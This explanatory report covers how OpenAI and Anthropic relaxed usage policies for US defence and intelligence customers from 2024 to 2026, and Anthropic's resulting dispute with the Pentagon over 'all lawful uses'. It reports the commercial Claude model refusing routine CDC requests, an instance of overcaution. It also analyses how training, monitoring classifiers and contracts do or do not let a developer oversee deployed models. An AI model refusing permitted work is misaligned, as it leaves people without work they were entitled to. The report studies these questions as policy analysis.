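# Usage-policy exceptions for government, military and intelligence customers of AI labs

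## From a ban on military use to negotiated exceptions, January 2024 to September 2025

Companies that sell access to large AI models publish a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the models and forms part of their contract. Customers agree not to use the model for fraud or weapons design, for example, and the company can suspend those who break the rules. Since 2024 the leading American developers have loosened their rules for defence and intelligence agencies, sometimes by rewriting the policy for everybody and sometimes through a government exception, a contract term that relaxes the general policy for one chosen government customer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dropped a flat ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its first exceptions that June. By early 2026 Anthropic's remaining limits had led to an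 open break with the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

In Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The first is training. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so it refuses some requests whatever the user's contract permits. The second is real-time monitoring by software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Innocent users also trigger this software, and Anthropic tells customers in its current *Usage Policy* that a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation. The third is the usage policy, which, unlike the other two, cannot stop a use unless someone notices the breach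 and acts on it.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran into this difference in 2025. It was using the general commercial model rather than a version adapted for government, and the model refused some of its prompts. These were presumably routine questions for a disease-control agency that would look alarming from a stranger, though the court did not describe them. A contractual exception would not have solved the problem because it does not retrain the model. Anthropic, its partners and the government had to arrange access that suited the agency's mission, and in emails with the Pentagon that winter Anthropic still called the issue "almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously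 or even negligently, or that the agency disliked the fix.

### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. OpenAI then removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new text told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions in *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* (2024).

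The old policy seemed to rule out any official work for the Pentagon, even paperwork. Under the new policy, an army office could use ChatGPT to process procurement orders, as long as it did not use the model to build a weapon or hurt someone.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. The rewrite was broad. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes a policy newly sorted into three lists, with new rules against collecting sensitive identifiers from users and against building chatbots for children under 13. But none of that required OpenAI to delete a phrase as plain as "military and warfare", and its second reason explains the deletion better. OpenAI told Engadget,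 for *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it was unclear whether its ban on "military" use allowed this. By that account, the edit resolved the uncertainty in favour of working with the Pentagon, which is a substantive change even if the first project was small.

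Critics thought the replacement text was too loose. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Intercept that the language was vague and left open how OpenAI meant to enforce it. Felix confirmed that the military, like anyone else, could not use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property, but he declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to legality. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, and that language models that invent facts could add to civilian casualties even when their use was legal.

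Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that a ban on developing weapons, if narrowly defined, still lets a company supply the operational systems around them. She called it disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming to have no part in weapons. A missile depends on the command and control systems that direct it, and a language model is far more likely to be used in those systems than in the missile. OpenAI's products in early 2024 could not fly a drone or fire a weapon, so a rule that covered only weapons themselves would have ruled out very little of what a military customer might want from them.

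It is harder to say how much protection the deletion removed. The Intercept had reported the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the old ban, and the journalists' review of custom chatbots suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. But the old ban did give outsiders a clear rule to check military projects against. By October 2024, according to OpenAI (2024), staff from its product policy and national security teams were deciding whether each proposed national security use was acceptable through a formal internal process, alongside the surviving bans on harming people and developing weapons. OpenAI has since written this arrangement into its *Usage policies* (2026), which forbid national security and intelligence uses without its approval and provide for case-by-case exceptions. These policies have been in force since November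 2026, so they came after the company's Pentagon deal of that February.

### Anthropic's exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic kept its general prohibitions and negotiated exceptions to them. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June, barred customers from producing or designing weapons and from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, giving facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. Police forces could use Claude for back-office work and finding missing persons, but for almost nothing else. Without an exception, an intelligence agency could have used Claude for little beyond administration.

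That month Anthropic announced a set of contractual exceptions for what it called "carefully selected government agencies". It was offering Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's cloud services for the US government and intelligence community. The selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples included combating human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats had time to prevent it. All other restrictions stayed, including those on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations.

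Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. All the Claude models on sale that summer were at level 2, so the limit excluded none of them. Anthropic would have to decide again before extending the exceptions to a more capable model at a higher level.

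Anthropic makes these exceptions under a single sentence in its usage policy, which is unchanged in the current version. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The sentence sets no outer limit on what an exception may permit, and it doesn't require Anthropic to consult anyone or publish the result.

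Critics pointed out in 2024 that Anthropic had described one exception but had not promised to disclose every exception, so the public could not know whether others existed. They also doubted enforcement, because Anthropic's staff cannot look at an agency's classified work and American intelligence agencies have exceeded legal limits before, as Edward Snowden's disclosures showed in 2013. A company with classified customers can reply that it cannot publish such contracts in full, and Anthropic did publish an outline when its policy did not require one. But an outline soon goes out of date, and much of what the public now knows about the later terms comes from court papers filed after the relationship had collapsed.

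### Into the classified networks

The exceptions gave agencies permission to use Claude, but Anthropic also needed a partner with the right accreditation to reach classified systems. It chose Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. On 7 November 2024 the two companies announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Palantir hosted the models in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold data classified up to secret. The companies advertised the service for processing large volumes of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents, and said officials would keep their authority over decisions. Anthropic's chief executive later said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei,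 2026) that the company had been the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks.

The legal consequence of this route was that the platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work. For much of this period, a contractor was therefore an intermediary between Anthropic and the soldiers and analysts who typed the prompts.

Other developers were also opening their models to military use. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen among the contractors that Meta allowed to build its Llama models into government applications. One partner, Scale AI, made a version called Defense Llama that can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities.

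Anthropic then changed the model as well as the contract, building a set of Claude versions called Claude Gov for US national security customers. The Pentagon began using them through partner platforms in March 2025, and Anthropic announced them publicly that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). They differ from commercial Claude at each of the three layers.

Problems like the CDC's arise in training, and Anthropic trained its Claude Gov models to "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may refuse to work with a document that has secrecy markings, which makes it useless to an analyst who reads mostly classified material. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, also describes fewer refusals of requests about military operations and threat analysis.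 Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no figures for the drop in refusals.

Anthropic has little ability to monitor how Claude Gov is used. The model has a limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but the District Court found that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene or alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and updating it requires replacing the whole model.

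That leaves a great deal depending on the contract, whose terms had been getting looser. By January 2026 the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners accepted permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In June 2024 Anthropic had said that no exception would allow malicious cyber operations. An operation under lawful orders is arguably not "malicious", and Anthropic's lawyers may have made that argument. Even so, a reader of the 2024 announcement would not have expected Claude to be available for attacks on foreign networks within two years.

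According to the court, two prohibitions remained in place throughout: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and strike targets with no human taking part in the decision. Anthropic maintains in its complaint that its policy has always banned both. The 2024 text did so in effect, through much broader bans on making weapons and on tracking people without consent, but it didn't mention autonomous weapons or single out Americans. As Anthropic relaxed its general rules for the Pentagon, it chose to keep the two specific limits.

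The court called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically, and found that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Of Anthropic's three layers, only training still affects what Claude Gov produces, and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed that layer. The critics of 2024 were right about the enforcement problem. The same facts weaken any suggestion that Anthropic could switch off its model during a military operation, a point that became important once the dispute went to court.

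The restrictions did not trouble the Pentagon at the time. While they were in force, its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic announced its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a two-year deal to build prototypes. The government could spend up to $200 million under the deal but did not promise to spend that much. The early work was to identify where Claude could be useful before designing a prototype for the department. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI received similar agreements with the same spending limit. The Pentagon therefore had four suppliers, although Claude had a head start on classified systems.

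### Friction over domestic surveillance

The first public sign of trouble came from the White House in September 2025 and concerned law enforcement more than the military. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic had refused contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's rules limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, because those agencies conduct surveillance. This was a serious obstacle for some contractors, since Claude was the only leading model cleared for certain top-secret settings.

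The account rests on two senior officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor. The officials suspected the company of enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics, and one complained that it was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. They also objected to vague terms that let Anthropic interpret its rules broadly. Albergotti agreed that the policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. He contrasted it with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seems to allow legally authorised monitoring. Critics of OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite had also complained of vagueness, but they feared that an undefined term would allow government use, while the officials were objecting to one that restricted it.

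Albergotti thought the refusals raised a general question about how much say a supplier should have once the government has bought its product. Microsoft does not ask whether an agency uses its spreadsheet software to count pencils or weapons. The comparison has some force, but spreadsheet software does not refuse tasks. The buyer of an AI model depends on how its maker trained it, whatever the contract permits, as the CDC discovered. An official could therefore want fewer restrictions in the contract, where the government can at least negotiate them, while Anthropic could conclude that the maker should specify which jobs its model is fit for.

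*Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* (Gizmodo, 2025) defended the limits on more practical grounds. American police have conducted surveillance without warrants before, so the article argued that a company that stays out of it is protecting itself legally as much as taking an ethical stand. The article also suggested that the officials' irritation pointed to widespread domestic surveillance that the government was trying to automate. That goes further than the reporting supports, because the officials had objected to a restriction but had not described a surveillance programme. An Anthropic representative told Gizmodo that the company had built Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community and that Claude was available throughout that community.

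At this stage the two sides still disagreed about individual exceptions, and both assumed that Anthropic would decide whether to grant them. That autumn the Pentagon challenged this assumption by asking Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses".

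## Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out over "all lawful uses", autumn 2025 to March 2026

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new system for giving its three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. In autumn 2025, Anthropic was negotiating to put Claude on it. The fullest account of what followed is in the summary judgment order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, Anthropic dated the demand to September and called it an abrupt change of position.

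Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This left little practical disagreement. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either of the banned things, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. The two sides were arguing mainly about whether a supplier could write any limit of its own into the contract, beyond what the law already required.

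From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief negotiator. The court described these private talks as consistently respectful.

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon turned its demand into general policy. In a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This left Michael much less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have gone against the secretary's written instruction.

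Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not reliably do what people intend. One of his seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A person can still make the final decision in such a system, but the Pentagon was planning work close to the limit Anthropic wanted to keep.

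### The Pentagon's case

Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to write the laws that bind them. Anthropic's limits would have added rules that neither had adopted and that Anthropic itself would write and interpret. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding such things. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the same point in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Someone who favours both bans could still accept this argument and ask Congress to enact them.

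Michael's more practical objection was that nobody can foresee every situation in which a commander might need an exception. He told Pirate Wires that he asked Anthropic about a swarm of hundreds of drones, too many for people to fight off, which an AI-guided laser might destroy, and that Anthropic agreed to an exception. He then asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic's team said this might be an exception too, but that he should call them each time he needed one. The Republic reported that Michael also used the 90-second scenario on a podcast and connected it with Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

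In a declaration to the District Court, Michael dated the remark to a meeting on 4 December 2025 and described it as a requirement to call Anthropic "in real time" for authorisation. Anthropic disputes this, and told the appeals court that it had never asked for a role in approving operational decisions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond the usage policy, and understood Michael to be describing an offer to allow exceptions.

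The two versions may be closer than they look. Anthropic could have meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer with 90 seconds has no time to request an exception that the company grants case by case. A standing exception for missile and drone defence would have covered both of Michael's examples, but not a scenario that neither side had thought of, and this is the strongest part of his argument.

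The Pentagon also worried about the model itself. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. James Harlow, a government lawyer, told a hearing in July that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check how it was built but cannot do the same with a frontier model (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). A refusal in combat could cost lives. But refusals come from training, as the CDC had found, so an "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented them, and Harlow's point about inspection applies to every developer's models.

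The Pentagon also says it wants neither of the banned uses. DW reported that its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, and Fortune (2026) reported that the department had publicly said it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions. On this view, Anthropic was risking a working relationship to prevent uses that nobody planned.

The Pentagon could change its intentions or its internal rules, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but does not need their approval. Hegseth's January memorandum had also set up a monthly board that could waive "non-statutory requirements", with no stated exception for the directive. Fortune pointed out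 that the two sides might also define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently, so even a sincere assurance could permit something that Anthropic meant to forbid.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended the limit on autonomous weapons mainly on engineering grounds. In an email of 15 January, Amodei explained the proposed guardrails to Michael in detail and wrote that they were based on Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise. His public statement of 26 February conceded more to the Pentagon than its critics usually acknowledged. Amodei granted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He had offered to work with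 the Pentagon on research to improve the models' reliability, but the department had not accepted.

A manufacturer is entitled to say what its product can safely do, and Anthropic knows Claude's weaknesses better than most customers do. But the argument that Claude is not reliable enough gets weaker as models improve. The Pentagon also tests each Claude model before approving it for operational use. If it had found a model good enough for some autonomous task, Anthropic's terms would still have prevented it from acting on that finding.

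The argument for the surveillance limit rests more on the law. As an example, Amodei said the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for very large numbers of people. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore permit the surveillance that worried him. Anthropic also had a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

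The democratic objection is strongest against this second limit, because filling gaps in the law is Congress's job. Anthropic answers that it was declining to supply a tool, which leaves the government free to get one elsewhere. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and in his February statement he promised to keep Claude available on the terms he had proposed for as long as the move required. It is hard to say that a company holds a veto when it offers to help its customer leave. But Hegseth himself eventually allowed six months for the move, and during that time the military would depend on a model whose maker had ruled out two uses.

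Anthropic also told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose. That was candid, but it probably weakened the engineering argument. Officials who might have deferred to a supplier on reliability had less reason to defer to it on values, and they could now suspect that its technical objections were really moral ones.

### The question about the Maduro raid

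In early January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude in the operation. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, and that the question had caused "real concerns" across the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive had put the question to an executive at Palantir.

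The Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, according to The Hill, as cited by Fortune. Parnell announced that the Pentagon was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic and said the Pentagon's partners must be willing to help American troops "win in any fight". Fortune reported that Michael told the All-In podcast in March that it had come as a shock how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic, and that he included the question to Palantir among the events that led to the break.

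Anthropic at first denied having had such a conversation. Its spokesperson said that Anthropic talked to partners, including Palantir, only about technical matters and not about Claude's part in particular missions, according to Logos Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI Linked to US Military Operation*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. At the July hearing that Parloff recorded, Harlow said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the "propriety" of using Claude in an operation, and that this was not a supplier's concern. He said the exact words were unsuitable for the public record. Anthropic's position had shifted by then. Its lawyer, Michael Mongan, did not contest that one executive had asked a third party about an operation. He argued that nobody had tried to interfere with it and that Amodei had assured Hegseth in person that Anthropic had no interest in doing so.

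The court papers do not name the operation. Journalists reported that the question was asked after the raid, which fits poorly with Harlow's reference to an operation that was still going on. The District Court could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or about Claude's ability to do the job. It found no sign that Anthropic had acted to stop the use. Both sides accepted that, before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei had told it he had no objection to the use.

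Michael wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use in question, so by the Pentagon's own account it had broken no rule, and Anthropic had blocked nothing. Officials were alarmed that a supplier had asked at all. Asking a partner is one of the few ways Anthropic can learn whether customers on classified systems are following the policy, so a contractual limit on classified work means very little if even a question counts as interference.

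### The deadline and the posts of 27 February

By February both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI surveillance and autonomous weapons abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject again with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

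Hegseth and Amodei met in Washington on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

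Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, because carrying out either one would have ended the Pentagon's dependence on a restricted Claude, by removing either Claude or the restrictions. But they are very difficult to reconcile as judgments about Anthropic, because a department that really expected a company to sabotage its models would have little reason to force it to supply more of them.

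The Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language overnight before the deadline. Anthropic told Fortune that this supposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand, though the company told Fortune it was not walking away from the talks. Michael wrote on social media that Amodei had a "God-complex".

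At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company.

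Both orders went beyond the contract in dispute. Hegseth's would have covered a defence contractor that used Claude only for civilian customers. Trump's applied to agencies that had nothing to do with weapons, and they complied quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models at once, and the head of the federal housing finance regulator announced his agency was ending all use of them.

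Even so, Michael and Amodei kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received letters, dated 3 March and signed by Hegseth, formally notifying it that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk with immediate effect. In his own memorandum supporting the designation, dated 2 March, Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party". He may have hoped to close a deal before the notice went out, since he added in his email that he was "running out of time". But it is hard to believe he saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur while preparing to sign a contract with it.

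### Whether two limits are too few

Anthropic's limits also do not protect foreigners abroad from mass surveillance, and its ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not cover a weapon if a person takes part in the decision to strike. The criticisms that Lucy Suchman and Heidy Khlaaf made of OpenAI's new policy in 2024 apply equally to the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon. The military could still use Claude in the command systems around a weapon, and an officer who has seconds to approve a target Claude has picked may not catch a mistake.

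Amodei's February statement suggests that Anthropic left these uses out on purpose. He supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and he called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He wants democracies to have strong military AI and regards the two bans as exceptions to that aim.

This position is coherent, but his arguments also apply to uses his limits don't cover. A model that can assemble scattered records into a picture of someone's life can do it to a shopkeeper in Jakarta as easily as to one in Ohio, and most foreigners are no threat to the United States. A person in the loop is a safeguard against an unreliable model only if that person has the time and information to overrule it, and Anthropic's ban, as Amodei and the court describe it, requires neither.

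## What OpenAI agreed to with the Pentagon, and whether existing law is limit enough

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added another. The next day it posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines" that rule out using its models for domestic mass surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

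The contract language on the same page is narrower than these promises. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Intelligence work that involves private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with two intelligence statutes, a presidential order and the Pentagon's own directives. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

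Nearly all of this restates duties the Pentagon already had. Anthropic's limits forbid some uses even where they are lawful, so its ban on mass surveillance would still apply if Congress legalised the practice. Most of OpenAI's original wording would permit whatever the new law permitted. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes OpenAI's guardrails as based on existing US regulations and Pentagon policies, which helps explain why the Pentagon could accept them on the day it punished Anthropic.

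### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI relies on its control of the technology to enforce red lines that existing law may not cover. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers on board a drone or other equipment in the field. OpenAI operates the safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests), which it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

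On that basis, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, "including Anthropic's". It said other labs had reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less and cannot monitor. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

Both criticisms have some merit. Anthropic's contract forbids more, but the company has almost no way to detect a breach. OpenAI may be able to detect one, but its contract has few rules beyond the law for a classifier to enforce. The safeguards would matter most if OpenAI used its "full discretion" over them to block lawful uses. A commander would then face the problem the Pentagon complained of with Claude, a model that refuses a legal order.

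*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number as that document. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, it successfully defended its safeguards, but the Pentagon had wanted them weaker.

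Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the contract. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment before releasing the document, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The amendment also lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. They may well notice misuse there, but their job is to help the military use the system, which makes it awkward for them to inspect that use as well.

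The cloud-only rule is an obstacle to drones that must find and strike targets after losing radio contact, because they need a model on board. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would therefore require edge deployment. But if a drone stays connected, a model on a distant server could choose a target and transmit it to the drone with no person involved. The Pentagon also accessed Claude through the cloud, and The Intercept recounts a Wall Street Journal report that US commanders used it for "target identification" in the Iran war. The report shows how close a cloud model can get to the decision to strike, though it does not show that Claude directed a weapon by itself.

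### The additions of 2 March

People inside and outside OpenAI objected to the first text of the deal. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Altman had meant the deal to calm the dispute, but conceded that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Fortune, 2026).

On 2 March OpenAI announced two additions. The first, which again refers to existing law, bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic spying on Americans. The Pentagon also said it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal information.

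The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. OpenAI can still serve them under a new agreement, so the terms for the agencies best equipped for surveillance remain undecided.

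The sentence about bought data is the most important change, because it appears to forbid something the law may allow. The Pentagon had told Anthropic that a supplier could not add its own limits to those in the law, but within days it accepted wording from OpenAI that looks much like such a limit. The Pentagon could answer that the sentence only records how it already reads the law. Even so, accepting the wording weakens the claim that a military supplier cannot reasonably ask for such a limit.

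### One request under three contracts

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone-location records for several million Americans from a data broker. It then asks a model to infer where each person lives, works and worships, and whom they meet.

Under Anthropic's terms, this is mass surveillance of Americans, and the contract forbids it even if the purchase was legal. But Anthropic would probably never learn of the breach unless Claude refused or someone told the company.

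The answer is much less certain under OpenAI's original wording. If the office bought the records lawfully and followed its own rules for handling them, its lawyers could argue that the monitoring was not "unconstrained". An intelligence office would also need a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and looking for foreign agents' contacts might qualify. The answer is far clearer under the March wording, because the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with bought data. OpenAI's classifiers might also catch the request.

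The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument. An office could say it was looking for foreign spies and that the profiles of Americans were a by-product. But OpenAI's new wording does not contain the word "mass", so read literally, it covers the tracking of a single American, which Anthropic's ban would not.

Under a bare "all lawful uses" clause, the only issue is whether the law allows the government to buy and analyse the records in this way. If the office's lawyers say it does, the supplier has no contractual ground to object.

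### What the law requires

OpenAI defends relying on the law by saying that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But lawyers may not regard buying data as surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether the government needs one to buy similar records on the open market, and agencies have bought such data without warrants. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop this, but the Senate did not pass it. Fortune (2026) called the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data "murky", so a contract that permits whatever is lawful does not clearly prohibit it.

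The executive branch cannot repeal the Fourth Amendment or the intelligence statutes by itself. But a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, the order on intelligence activities that OpenAI's contract cites, and the Pentagon can revise its own directives. The order and directives make up much of the remaining limits on data the government buys where statutes barely cover it.

The law on weapons gives even less protection, because the main rule is Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that such judgment does not require manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

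The directive does impose a demanding review. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an "urgent military need". Congress now requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, but the deputy secretary does not need its consent.

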